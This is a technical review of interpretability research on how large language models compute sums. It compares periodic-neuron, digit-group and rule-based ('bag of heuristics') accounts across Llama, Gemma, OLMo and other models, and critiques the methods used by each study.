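That count depends on the definition of a split. The criterion requires the gate and up vectors each to overlap at least 50% more with one input's subspace than with the other's. As written, it would also count a neuron whose gate and up vectors both overlap more with the *same* input's subspace. On plain addition, all 28 neurons looked mixed. This may be related to the poor separation of the two addends before the layer, since a neuron can read two inputs separately only if they lie in different subspaces of the residual stream.

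A single split neuron doesn't compute the sum. If its gate and up values follow cosines of the two inputs' angles and the gate is large and positive, its activation is roughly proportional to

$$\cos\alpha\cos\beta=\tfrac12\cos(\alpha+\beta)+\tfrac12\cos(\alpha-\beta).$$

The first term is useful because it depends on the sum, while the second depends on the difference between the inputs, which is irrelevant to the answer. For an idealised version of the period-5 neuron just described, the product of cosines is 1 for 15 + 6 and 0.10 for 16 + 5, although both sums are 21. Averaging over all prompts with the same sum cancels the second term for every period except 2, so the neuron's averaged activations look more like a function of the sum alone than its activations on individual prompts do.

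Other neurons have to make up the difference. Feucht and colleagues held the offset fixed, varied the starting hour and added up what the six period-5 neurons wrote in the period-5 plane. The total turned around the circle roughly in step with the correct sum, even though each neuron's write vector is fixed. The groups of ReLU neurons in small networks similarly combine several fixed directions into one that none of them has. The result also answers part of what Kantamneni and Tegmark left open, because it shows which neurons build the sum and how their outputs combine. It is still unclear whether the neurons follow the trigonometric identities exactly.

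### Four hours after 18:00

For "four hours after 18:00", the layer has to combine 18 and 4. The angles in this table are calculated from the periods, while the last column describes what each group's neurons actually wrote.

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of 22 | Output of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | Strong, in the right direction |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | Strong, in the right direction |
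| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | Strong, in the right direction |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | Strong, in the right direction |
| 50 | 129.6° | 28.8° | 158.4° | Close to zero |
| 100 | 64.8° | 14.4° | 79.2° | Close to zero |

In every row, the angle of 22 is the sum of the other two angles, minus 360° where necessary. Within each active group, the neurons' write vectors, scaled by their activations, add up to an arrow that points towards the angle of 22.

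Suppose later layers give the four active groups equal weight and score each candidate by its distance from the arrows, as in the constructed example of 8 + 6. The right answer, 22, then scores 4. Its neighbours 21 and 23 score 1.07, and 12 and 32 score 2. But 2 and 42 also score 4, because all four periods divide 20. So on this prompt, the 28 neurons determine the sum only up to a multiple of 20. Something else must rule out 02:00, perhaps a rough estimate of size from other neurons or layers.

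### Two parity neurons

Although the period-10 group already distinguishes odd sums from even ones, Llama has two neurons of period 2. One, number 10297, responds when an even and an odd number add up to an odd one. The other, number 1712, responds only when both inputs are even. (This description leaves out two odd inputs, whose sum is also even.)

The write vectors of these two neurons have a cosine of 0.997 within the addition subspace, but the neurons push the residual stream in opposite directions because neuron 1712 has a negative activation. Its gate responds to whether the inputs are odd or even and determines when the neuron is active. Its up value varies little with the inputs and is negative on most prompts, which makes the neuron's output negative.

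The sign of that cosine is arbitrary, because reversing both the up vector and the write vector of neuron 1712 would change it to −0.997 without changing Llama's behaviour. We can tell from the weights that the two neurons write along the same line, but we need their activations to tell whether they write in the same direction.

Setting just these two neurons to zero on the months task moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. The scores for 18 + 4 may explain why. Removing the period-2 group cuts 22's lead over its neighbours 21 and 23 from 2.93 points to 0.93 but leaves its lead over 12 and 32 at 2. Removing a redundant group can therefore reduce the right answer's lead over particular wrong answers, even though the other groups still favour that answer.

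### Missing periods, steering and other models

The 28 neurons probably leave out some that matter for large numbers. When Feucht and colleagues silenced the rest of the layer, most of the additional errors occurred where both addends were large. They suspect that their cut-off excluded some neurons with long periods. The periods of the 28 also suggest that some neurons are missing, because circles whose periods all divide 100 cannot distinguish 50 from 150, yet Llama answers sums up to 200 almost perfectly.

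Feucht and colleagues also used the probes trained on addition to steer the residual stream toward a chosen sum. For example, changing the sum in "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should make Llama answer June. On average this worked in all four tasks, but only when they enlarged the circles to ten times their usual radius. Results for single prompts varied, and steering "three months after January" mostly failed. The swaps between prompts needed no enlargement, so the learned subspaces probably contain something that the circles leave out. Activations at ten times their normal size may also affect later layers in ways that ordinary prompts never do.

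Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that add an offset. They did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February, and they caution against assuming that other models use the same mechanism. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) supports this caution. They also learned subspaces for arithmetic answers and ranked the directions within them by how closely each matched the periodic planes. Swapping the 11 best-matching directions produced about 84% of the effect of swapping the full subspace in Llama-3.1-8B, but about 23% in Gemma4-12B-it. Steering along the periodic directions made the intended number the top answer in 52% of attempts in Llama and about 5% in Gemma, which is close to chance.

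Even in Llama, the 84% doesn't measure how much of the answer is periodic, because the 11 directions match the periodic planes only loosely, with an average squared cosine of 13%, and contain much else. Llama writes a two-digit answer as one token, whereas Gemma writes it digit by digit. Juan and colleagues examined Gemma at a late layer, just before the first digit. Gemma might still use periodic neurons in an earlier layer or at another position, although steering also failed at the other layers and positions they tried.

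## Do separate neurons produce separate digits?

Llama-3-8B writes the answer to 347 + 231 as a single token, so at the last position of the prompt it has to score 578 above numbers with one wrong digit, such as 577, 568 and 478. Gemma 2 9B writes numbers one digit per token, so at the same position it only has to choose the 5, and it can compute the 7 and the 8 in later forward passes.

The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B divide the work on a sum by period, and none of their groups corresponds to the tens digit. Baeumel and colleagues propose a different division for the closely related Llama-3-8B, in which separate groups of feed-forward neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits in parallel and largely independently. They report the same for Llama-3-70B and OLMo 2 7B.

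### Earlier evidence for digits

The idea that a model computes each digit in a separate stream comes from small models. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a small transformer on five-digit additions such as 54321 + 77779. The model learned the digits of the answer semi-independently, which suggested to them that it runs a separate stream of computation for each digit. But the model writes one digit per token, so it produces each digit at its own position in the text. A feed-forward layer applies the same weights at every position, so the separate streams could all use the same neurons.

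*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), a follow-up, covers 46 small models, 29 of which exceeded 99.99% accuracy on sums of up to 13 digits. These models work from left to right and gradually determine which digits receive a carry. Models that learned both operations reused their addition circuitry for subtraction.

The computation that produces a digit need not represent that digit. Before targeted training, the small models in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) got fewer than 1% of unfamiliar three-digit sums right. At the hundreds position, they were strongly biased toward a digit that only indicates whether a carry has arrived from the tens.

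The first evidence about digits in large models concerned how they represent numbers. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) asked Llama-3-8B which of two numbers is larger when only one digit differs. The model was wrong 8% of the time when the hundreds digit differed and 6% when the units digit differed. If it placed numbers on a line, a difference of several hundred should have been much easier to detect than a difference of a few units. Levy and Geva also trained probes to read a number's digits from the model's activations. The probes were 91% accurate in base 10, 67% in base 5 and at most 16% in the other bases tested. In base 1,000, where the whole number is one digit, accuracy was zero.

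A model that stores numbers as digits might not add them digit by digit, and it might use the same neurons for every digit. Baeumel and colleagues investigated both possibilities.

### Finding the groups and swapping them

Each of their prompts contains one solved example followed by the question, as in "157 + 431 = 588; 347 + 231 =". They generated 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers with three-digit results, none with a carry. For each digit position, they grouped the neurons whose Fisher score was above a cut-off.

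Baeumel and colleagues started their search at the layer where attention brings the numbers to the last position. In Llama-3-8B, the first number arrives in layer 16 and the second in layer 15, so they swapped neurons in layers 15 to 24 when the two prompts differed only in the second number. Extending the range to layer 28 made little difference.

Interchange interventions then tested whether each group of neurons controls its own digit. For example, replacing the units neurons' activations in 347 + 231 with their activations from 261 + 512 should change the answer from 578 to 573. The units neurons would then support 3, from 1 + 2, while the hundreds and tens neurons would still support 5 and 7.

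The tests used 200 pairs of prompts per dataset, such as 123 + 456 = 579 as the base and 123 + 562 = 685 as the source. A successful units swap changes the base answer to 575, a tens swap to 589 and a hundreds swap to 679. If a units swap also moved the tens digit, the answer would be 585.

The table gives the results for addition when the second number differed. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the model's answer changed from the base result to the intended mixture. The remaining columns give the average change in probability, in percentage points. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

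| Model | Group | Cut-off | Flip rate | Base result | Intended mixture | Other mixtures and source result | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Units | 0.6 | 51% | −78.9 | +30.9 | +18.2 | +29.8 |
| | Tens | 0.5 | 33% | −57.3 | +22.8 | +8.4 | +26.1 |
| | Hundreds | 0.9 | 68.5% | −77.0 | +45.6 | +6.7 | +24.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | Units | 0.5 | 24% | −36.9 | +23.2 | +6.4 | +7.3 |
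| | Tens | 0.5 | 15% | −28.7 | +17.7 | +3.4 | +7.6 |
| | Hundreds | 0.6 | 33.5% | −41.4 | +29.7 | +2.4 | +9.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Units | 0.4 | 44% | −86.2 | +27.8 | +23.7 | +34.7 |
| | Tens | 0.8 | 54% | −83.2 | +42.6 | +11.2 | +29.5 |
| | Hundreds | 0.8 | 51.5% | −77.8 | +37.4 | +6.3 | +34.1 |

In all nine rows, the intended mixture gained more than any other mixture. There are hundreds of possible three-digit answers, so even a flip rate of 15% is far above what random damage would produce. The pattern also held when the first number differed instead. It held for subtraction too, though the tens swap changed only 7.5% of the 70B model's subtractions as intended. These swaps are good evidence that the groups carry information about particular digits and that the models use it.

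### Where the lost probability goes

The groups are less independent than the flip rates suggest. In the units swap in Llama-3-8B, the base result lost 78.9 points, and the other seven combinations of digits together gained 49.1. About 30 points went to answers that contain a digit from neither result or that are not three-digit numbers. If the swap had only replaced one digit with another, these answers would have gained nothing.

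One possible reason is that the units group contains only some of the neurons that determine the last digit. The swap would then replace only part of their contribution, and the old and new parts could add up to a third digit, as they did in the constructed example of 8 + 6. Baeumel and colleagues report probabilities only for the eight combinations, so their results don't show which other answers became more likely.

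Some swaps also changed digits they were not meant to change. The units swap in Llama-3-8B added 10.6 points to the mixture that takes both the units and the tens digit from the source, about a third of what it added to the intended mixture. In OLMo, the units swap added 11.3 points to the mixture that keeps the base's units digit and takes the *hundreds* digit from the source. The hundreds swap in Llama-3-8B had smaller side effects, the largest being 5 points, against 45.6 for the intended mixture.

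The 70B model had the lowest flip rates, but its swaps were the most selective. In the units swap, the intended mixture received 63% of the probability that the base result lost, compared with 39% in Llama-3-8B and 32% in OLMo. The swap usually left the 70B model's answer unchanged, perhaps because the selected groups omit many of the relevant neurons or because neurons outside them perform the same function.

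### How separate are the groups?

The three digit groups are very large, covering 60.3% of the neurons in an average layer of Llama-3-8B. This figure must be the share of neurons that belong to at least one group, because if each group were that large, any two would share at least a fifth of the layer. Together, the groups contain about 8,600 neurons per layer, compared with 28 in the layer that Feucht and colleagues studied. Most of the 8,600 probably respond to digits without being needed for the answer.

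Baeumel and colleagues call the groups largely distinct and report less than 2% overlap between them at cut-offs of 0.7 and above. But in Llama-3-8B, only the hundreds group had its best cut-off in that range, at 0.9. The best cut-offs for the units and tens were 0.6 and 0.5, and the paper gives no overlap figure for cut-offs that low. (The appendix that reports the 60.3% swaps these two values.)

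The low overlap at high cut-offs is also partly a product of the Fisher score. The score $F$ is the variance between digit pairs divided by the variance within them, so the share of a neuron's variance that depends on the digits at one position is

$$\frac{F}{1+F}.$$

The sums have no carries, so the digits at one position are independent of the digits at another, and the shares of a neuron's variance for different positions can't add up to much more than 100%. At a cut-off of 0.7, a neuron needs a share of at least 41% to enter one group, so it needs at least 82% in total to enter two. At a cut-off of 1, two groups would take up all of its variance. Very few neurons could therefore belong to two groups at these cut-offs, even in a model that mixed its digits thoroughly.

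Lower cut-offs allow more overlap between the groups. A neuron can enter the units group if the units digit explains 38% of its variation, and the tens group if the tens digit explains 33%. Even if a neuron belongs only to the tens group, two thirds of its variation may come from other things, including the other digits, and a swap copies that variation too. This may be why the hundreds group, which has the strictest cut-off, gave the cleanest result in Llama-3-8B.

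Two missing checks would help show how much of the effect depends on the particular neurons in a group. Baeumel and colleagues do not report swaps of random groups of the same size. They also tried seven cut-offs for each group and reported the one with the best result, apparently without testing it on separate pairs of prompts. This probably makes the flip rates somewhat too high, but it can't account for the whole effect, because the best cut-offs and the results were similar when the other number varied.

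Baeumel and colleagues also found that addition and subtraction share few neurons. Among the 100 highest-scoring neurons per layer, the average overlap was 19% for the units, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds. They read this as mostly separate circuits, but the overlap is far greater than chance would produce, since two random sets of 100 neurons from a layer of 14,336 would share only 0.7%. The figures for longer lists are harder to interpret. In layer 24, the hundreds lists for the two operations share no neurons even among the top 1,000, while two random lists of that length would share about 70, though some of the lists may have had fewer than 1,000 entries.

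### Carries

In ordinary sums, 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits produce a carry, which changes the tens digit. To test how the groups handle carries, Baeumel and colleagues swapped the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578, which has no carry. The answer would be 582 if the swap transferred both the units digit and the carry, and 572 if it transferred only the digit.

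The second kind of answer gained much more probability across 200 pairs. The same happened with a carry from the tens to the hundreds. For example, swapping the tens group from 347 + 482 = 829 into the same base favoured 528 over 628. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle carries.

The tests support the narrower conclusion that the tens neurons do not take the carry from the units neurons' output. During the swap, the tens neurons still receive the base prompt's numbers, in which 7 + 1 produces no carry. If they compute the carry from those numbers, the swap would give the results Baeumel and colleagues observed. Swapping the tens neurons instead would test this. In the prompt whose answer is 762, the tens digit is 4 + 1 plus the carry, so inserting that prompt's tens group into 347 + 231 should give 568 if the group includes the carry and 558 if it doesn't.

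The selection method also makes it hard to find carries inside the groups. None of the 1,000 prompts used to select neurons involved a carry, so a neuron that activates only when the units digits add up to 10 or more would have been inactive and could not have entered any group.

The first test also shows that the units group encodes the last digit of the sum even when the units digits add up to more than 9. No pair of units digits in the selection prompts had a sum that large, yet the group transferred the 2 of 7 + 5 = 12. A neuron whose response repeats every ten would do this automatically.

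### When the model writes one digit at a time

Gemma 2 9B is a useful comparison because it has to produce only the hundreds digit at the end of the prompt. The two numbers reach the last position in layer 28. From that layer on, the hundreds group makes up 70% to 90% of the neurons in an average layer and remains large up to the final layer. The tens group is large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrinks sharply. The units group is empty because no neuron reached even the lowest cut-off.

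The tens group may help determine whether a carry will change the hundreds digit. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models look only one digit ahead when they add. This is enough for 347 + 285, because 4 + 8 produces a carry whatever the units are. It is not enough for 347 + 255, where the tens add up to 9 and the hundreds digit is 5 or 6 depending on whether the units produce a carry. Sums of two numbers seldom depend on the units in this way, so the shortcut works fairly well for them. It fails more often when more numbers are added, because the carries become harder to predict.

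Swapping Gemma's hundreds group raised the probability of the source's hundreds digit by 87 to 92 percentage points. Baeumel and colleagues call this somewhat trivial, since the swap replaces most of each layer. The empty units group is more informative because it shows that the Fisher score does not find a group for every digit in the prompt, even though Gemma reads the units digits just as Llama does. The groups in Llama therefore seem to reflect the digits that the model is about to write.

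Baeumel and colleagues conclude that digit groups exist whichever way a model splits numbers into tokens. For Gemma, the evidence better fits a layer that works on the next digit, and perhaps briefly on the one after it. It doesn't show three results computed side by side at one position, which is what makes Llama interesting.

### Controlling a digit with far fewer neurons

In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used much smaller groups of neurons to change single digits in Llama-3-8B's answers, on sums that could include carries. They swapped neurons one at a time in layers 16 to 31 and selected the 320 with the largest effect on the answer. Setting these to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while setting 320 random neurons to zero left it at 92.1%.

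A linear classifier could identify each digit of the result with over 90% accuracy from the activations of the 320 neurons. Du and colleagues used its weights to rank the neurons for each value of each digit, such as "the units digit is 6". To change the answer to 120 + 16 from 136 to 137, they set the top 50 neurons for a units digit of 6 to zero, then set the top 50 for a units digit of 7 to their average activation over all prompts whose answers end in 7. This average works better than activations from a single source prompt because the effects of the prompts' different tens and hundreds digits largely cancel out.

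With 50 neurons, this worked in 81.4% of cases for the units digit and 68.1% for the tens. For the hundreds, it worked in only 39.0%, even with 100 neurons. Baeumel and colleagues found the reverse in the same model, where their hundreds swap was the most successful. The range of sums explains part of the difference. Answers below 200 almost never changed, with success rates of 1% to 2%, and Baeumel and colleagues tested no such sums. For answers of 200 or more, the success rate averaged 48%, still lower than for the other digits. As in the swaps of whole groups, control was weaker in Llama-3-70B, at 42.3% for the units.

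Fifty neurons can therefore control a digit about as well as the thousands in the larger groups, or better, but different digits may still share neurons. With ten possible values for each of three digits, there would be 30 lists of 50 neurons, or 1,500 entries. Since there are only 320 neurons, each would appear on almost five lists on average. Du and colleagues do not report how much the lists for units, tens and hundreds overlap, or how often the other two digits stayed the same.

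The lists for different values of the same digit must overlap, since ten lists of 50 total 500, which is more than 320. Some of the results suggest how they overlap. Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked 95% of the time and to a 9 worked 93%, but changing it to a 4 worked only 30%. Success depended on how far apart the digits are on a circle of ten, where 0 and 9 are neighbours. Separate on-off switches for each digit would not produce this pattern.

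### Two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a different division of work in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One route estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first gives a sum near 92 and the second gives a last digit of 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

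With this division, the model needs no separate step for the carry. Adding the tens digits of 36 and 59 gives 8, which is one too few because it leaves out the carry from 6 + 9. An estimate of the whole sum already includes the carry, and if it is off by less than 5, the last digit determines the exact sum. Zhou and colleagues found a similar split between size and remainders in GPT-2-XL, although there the split was mostly between feed-forward and attention layers.

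If Llama-3-8B worked this way, swapping the units group would leave the rough estimate in place. In the carry tests, when the base result is 578 and the new last digit is 2, a rough estimate near 578 favours 582, which is 4 away, over 572, which is 6 away. The digit account predicts 572. For some other pairs both accounts predict the same answer, but if all digit combinations are equally common, the rough estimate should favour answers like 572 and answers like 582 about equally often. Baeumel and colleagues found a much larger gain for answers like 572, so Llama's tens digit probably doesn't come from a rough estimate alone.

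The two models may add numbers differently, and the methods also differ. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million learned features, and traced connections between these features rather than between neurons. The replacement is imperfect, so they treat the routes they find as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. They say the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. Two routes that use separate features could also share many neurons, because each feature can represent a direction that combines several neurons.

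## Do the neurons follow rules, digits or periodic functions?

A neuron in the last layer of Llama-3-8B activates on additions with results around 250, and its write vector promotes the tokens 250 to 259 more than any other numbers. This behaviour fits a rule ("the result lies between 240 and 270"), a pair of digits (a 2 followed by a 5) or the peak of a periodic function. The results from the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B support the periodic description, while those from swapping whole groups support the digit description. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each raise the scores of some answers.

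### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B prompts such as "226 − 68 =", using all four basic operations and operands from 0 to 300. They repeated the main experiments on Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Linear classifiers could read the answer accurately only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, so they searched for neurons in the last 16 of the 32 layers. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value on an unrelated prompt and measured how the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed. The right answer's score stayed high when they kept the 200 neurons per layer with the largest effects, about 1.5% of the layer, and mean-ablated the rest.

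They then plotted each neuron's activation over a grid of first and second operands, and sorted the patterns they saw into five types.

| Type | The neuron activates when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | result between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | an operand or the result leaves a given remainder | first operand is even |
| Digit pattern | an operand or the result fits a three-digit template | 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
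| Identical operands | both operands are equal | 68 − 68, where the neuron favours 0 |
| Multiple results (division only) | the quotient is one of two to four unrelated numbers | 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons respond to the result and push the output towards it. Others respond to a single operand and often write information for later layers to process. One neuron in layer 17, for example, matches two rules: the first operand leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5, and so does the second. Nine of the ten tokens it promotes most end in 2, although the sum of two such operands ends in 4 or 9.

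An algorithm matched neurons to rules. If $k$ of the prompts on the grid satisfied a rule, the algorithm took the $k$ prompts on which the neuron scored highest and counted a match when at least 60% of them satisfied the rule. For a rule about an operand, the score was the neuron's activation; for a rule about the result, the activation was multiplied by the vocabulary projection's value for the right answer. A neuron could match several rules, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons selected for each operation matched at least one.

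Some of these rules are easy to match. A neuron that ignored the operands would score about 0.5 on "the result is even", so the 0.6 threshold is easy to reach for that rule, though hard for a rule that covers 5% of the prompts. A neuron whose activation simply grows with the first operand would match a range rule for first operands of about 200 to 300. Judging the 91% would require knowing how many unimportant neurons in the same layers also match a rule.

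Nikankin and colleagues also tested the rules with two ablations. In the first, they set every neuron that matched a rule to zero, then compared 100 prompts that satisfied the rule with 100 that did not. Accuracy on the prompts that satisfied it fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and accuracy on the others fell less. In the second, they took a single prompt and zeroed the neurons that best matched the rules it satisfied. This lowered accuracy far more than zeroing the same number of neurons that matched other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint they examined, from 23,000 training steps onwards.

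### One neuron under three descriptions

A neuron that activates when a sum leaves remainder 4 on division by 5 could be following a rule or a periodic function. If it follows a rule, its activation is 1 for those sums and 0 for all others. If it follows a cosine of period 5, sums one away activate it partly and sums two away give it a negative activation. A neuron that cannot go negative might follow only the positive half of the cosine.

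| Sum | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Variance at period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Positive half of the cosine | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 85% |

The last column shows that a rule is also a sum of waves. For a sum $s$, the rule equals

$$0.2+0.4\cos\frac{2\pi(s-4)}{5}+0.4\cos\frac{4\pi(s-4)}{5},$$

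which has as much variance at period 2.5 as at period 5. A neuron's pattern can therefore repeat every five numbers without being a cosine. Zhou and colleagues found waves near both periods in GPT-2-XL, as rule-like neurons would produce, although separate neurons for the two periods would produce them too.

On the digit account, only the units digit should matter to this neuron, so it should respond to 14, 24 and 104 exactly as it does to 4. All three rows lead to this prediction, so the neuron's responses can't distinguish digits from a rule or a cosine, though they can help distinguish a rule from a cosine.

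The matching algorithm cannot distinguish a rule from a cosine, because it checks only which prompts rank highest. Both the rule and the cosine rank sums with remainder 4 above all others, so both get a perfect score of 1.

The algorithm can also get the period wrong. Suppose a gated neuron's activation follows a cosine of period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 4, and the projection of its write vector onto number tokens follows the same cosine. For a sum ending in 9, the activation is −1 and the projection's value for the right answer is also −1, so their product is 1, the same as for a sum ending in 4. The neuron would score 1 on "remainder 4 on division by 5" and only 0.5 on "ends in 4", so the algorithm would assign the division-by-5 rule to a neuron with period 10.

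The ablations by rule leave the same ambiguity. If a period-5 neuron's output follows the same cosine as its activation, its contribution to the right answer is the square of that cosine, which is 1 for sums that leave remainder 4 when divided by 5, 0.10 for sums one away and 0.65 for sums two away. Removing the neuron would then do the most damage on prompts that satisfy the rule, as Nikankin and colleagues found. Splitting the remaining prompts by their distance from the rule could distinguish the two accounts. A cosine predicts more damage two away than one away, while a strict rule predicts none at either distance.

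### Neurons that can decide

The neurons with periods of 20 and 50 in Llama-3.1-8B respond to the units and tens digits together. For example, a period-20 neuron that peaks at 4 has an activation of 1 when the sum is 4 or 24, 0.31 when it is 20 and −1 when it is 14. The layer that Feucht and colleagues studied therefore does not treat the digits as strictly independent.

However, it fails by less than one might expect. The table shows how much of a cosine's variance each digit of the sum explains when all sums from 0 to 99 are equally common.

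| Period | Units digit alone | Tens digit alone | Only both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 or 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 0–82% | 18–100% |
| 50 | 0% | 88% | 12% |
| 100 | 0% | 97% | 3% |

A model built entirely from these periods would contain some neurons that look like units neurons and others that look very much like tens neurons. The exception is period 20, where the result depends on where the neuron peaks. For a neuron that peaks at 4, 24 and 44, the tens digit explains 80% of the variance, which gives a Fisher score of about 3.9. Baeumel and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 for the tens group in Llama-3-8B, so they would have included this neuron. A neuron of the same period that peaks at 9, 29 and 49 would score 0.02 for the tens and 0 for the units, and would be in neither group. A periodic model could therefore also produce digit groups when neurons are sorted by Fisher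 score, and the search would miss some of the neurons that violate digit independence most.

A neuron that activates for results from 200 to 290 is harder to interpret. It could follow a range rule, respond to a hundreds digit of 2, or follow a periodic function with a period of 1,000 and a peak at 245. Its response near the edges of the range can distinguish these possibilities.

| Sum | 195 | 205 | 285 | 295 | 305 |
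|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 200 to 290 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds digit of 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wave | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

A sharp jump at 200 would rule out a single long wave, and a drop after 290 would rule out the hundreds digit. Adding shorter waves to the long one could make the edge steeper, so a moderately steep edge would be weak evidence either way. Nikankin and colleagues tested only ranges with certain lengths and starting points, so the ranges they report do not locate the edges precisely. They mention that a neuron that activates for operands from 105 to 205 would be labeled "100 to 200".

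Some published examples fit one account better than the others. The ten tokens that one neuron in the last layer promotes most, including 164, 464, 363 and 63, all end in 63 or 64. This pattern depends on the last two digits together and not on the hundreds digit, so it fits a periodic function with period 100 better than a neuron for a single digit. A neuron in the first layer, which processes each operand separately, activates for numbers near 17 or 170. These two numbers look alike as text, but they are far apart and have no digit in the same place, so neither a single periodic function nor a digit position explains the pattern.

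Divisors that don't fit base 10 are the clearest problem for explanations based on digits or decimal periods. Nikankin and colleagues tested remainders for the divisors 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15, and left out 12, 14 and everything from 16 up because no neuron matched. This implies that some neurons matched rules for 7, 11 and 13. No single digit determines the remainders for these divisors, and none of the six periods in Llama-3.1-8B would produce them. The matches may come from multiplication or division, where multiples of 7 matter more than they do in addition.

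One such neuron, in layer 29, comes from subtraction and matches the rule that the result is a multiple of 8. Seven of its top ten tokens are multiples of 96, such as 192, 384 and 768. Neither the rule nor a wave of period 8 explains this pattern, because both would favour 8, 16 and 24 just as much. The neuron looks more like a memorised association with certain numbers.

### Different sums, layers and selection methods

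The three studies selected different neurons on different prompts, so their results do not directly contradict each other. The table compares their main experiments on addition in the 8B models.

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Baeumel and colleagues | Feucht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Operands | 0 to 300 | three digits, no carries | 1 to 100 |
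| Layers | 16 to 31 | 15 to 24 | 18 |
| Basis for selecting neurons | effect on the answer | Fisher score for digit pairs | overlap with a learned subspace |
| Neurons selected | 200 per layer | about 8,600 per layer | 28 |

These choices affect which patterns can appear. Feucht and colleagues used sums of at most 200, and in that range a wave of period 1,000 looks like a gentle slope and the hundreds digit hardly varies. When the digit pairs are the labels, neurons that combine two digits tend to get low scores. Even the same model can look different from one paper to another. Kantamneni and Tegmark described addition in GPT-J with a helix, while Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in GPT-J and other models. GPT-J answered only 23% of their additions correctly.

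### Are the rules fragments of digit groups?

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the rules may partly be fragments of digit groups. A neuron for "remainder 4 on division by 5" would belong to the units group, and one for "200 to 290" to the hundreds group. To explore this, they took the 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores for each digit in each of layers 15 to 24 of Llama-3-8B, up to 600 neurons. For each neuron and digit position, they plotted the average activation on a ten-by-ten grid of the two operands' digits.

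Many of the plots showed clear patterns of the kinds that Nikankin and colleagues describe. In the units group, one neuron responded to even results, another to results ending in 6, and a third to second operands ending in 2. A tens neuron responded to first operands with a 0 in the tens place, and a hundreds neuron responded to results from 900 to 999. The rules typically involved the digit position of the neuron's group.

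Baeumel and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the way the neurons were selected explains much of the match. A neuron is on the units list because the units digits explain a large part of its activation, so its pattern over those digits will be clear. The plots average over the other digits, which hides any dependence on combinations of digits. For example, a neuron of period 20 would look flat on the units grid, because its responses to even and odd tens digits cancel.

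The neuron for 900 to 999 is also ambiguous because no result in the dataset exceeds 999. A neuron whose response grows with the sum would therefore respond most strongly when the hundreds digit is 9. A neuron for results from 400 to 499 would be better evidence that neurons respond to digits, since its response would have to fall both below 400 and above 499.

The plots show that individual neurons in the digit groups don't compute a whole digit on their own. The parity neuron, for example, can determine the units digit only together with other neurons in its group, like a period-2 neuron in the periodic account.

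### From symbols to words and code

If a neuron follows a rule about numbers, it should keep following it when the same sum appears in a word problem or a line of Python. Naganna and colleagues tested this in three Llama-3 models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. In the 8B model, this left 784 neurons for addition. When they mean-ablated all other neurons in those layers, addition and subtraction approached full performance once the shared set reached about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Performance was much worse when they kept random sets of the same size instead.

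They then applied the matching algorithm separately in each format. The algorithm found a rule for 594 of the 784 addition neurons, and 96% of these neurons had a rule in every format. Each rule belongs to a family, such as "result range" or "operand remainder". The table gives the share of neurons in the 8B model that had exactly the same families in all three formats, and the share expected if the labels were shuffled.

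| Operation | Same families in all formats | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% |

The agreement is far from complete, but it is far above chance, so these neurons respond to similar properties of the numbers in all three formats. Part of the disagreement may come from the cut-off, since a neuron that scores 0.61 in one format and 0.59 in another changes its label though its behaviour hardly changes. For addition, a measure that gives credit for partial agreement was higher, at 0.70, compared with 0.32 for shuffled labels. But the families are broad, so a neuron could switch from remainder 4 on division by 5 to remainder 2 on division by 3 and stay in the same family.

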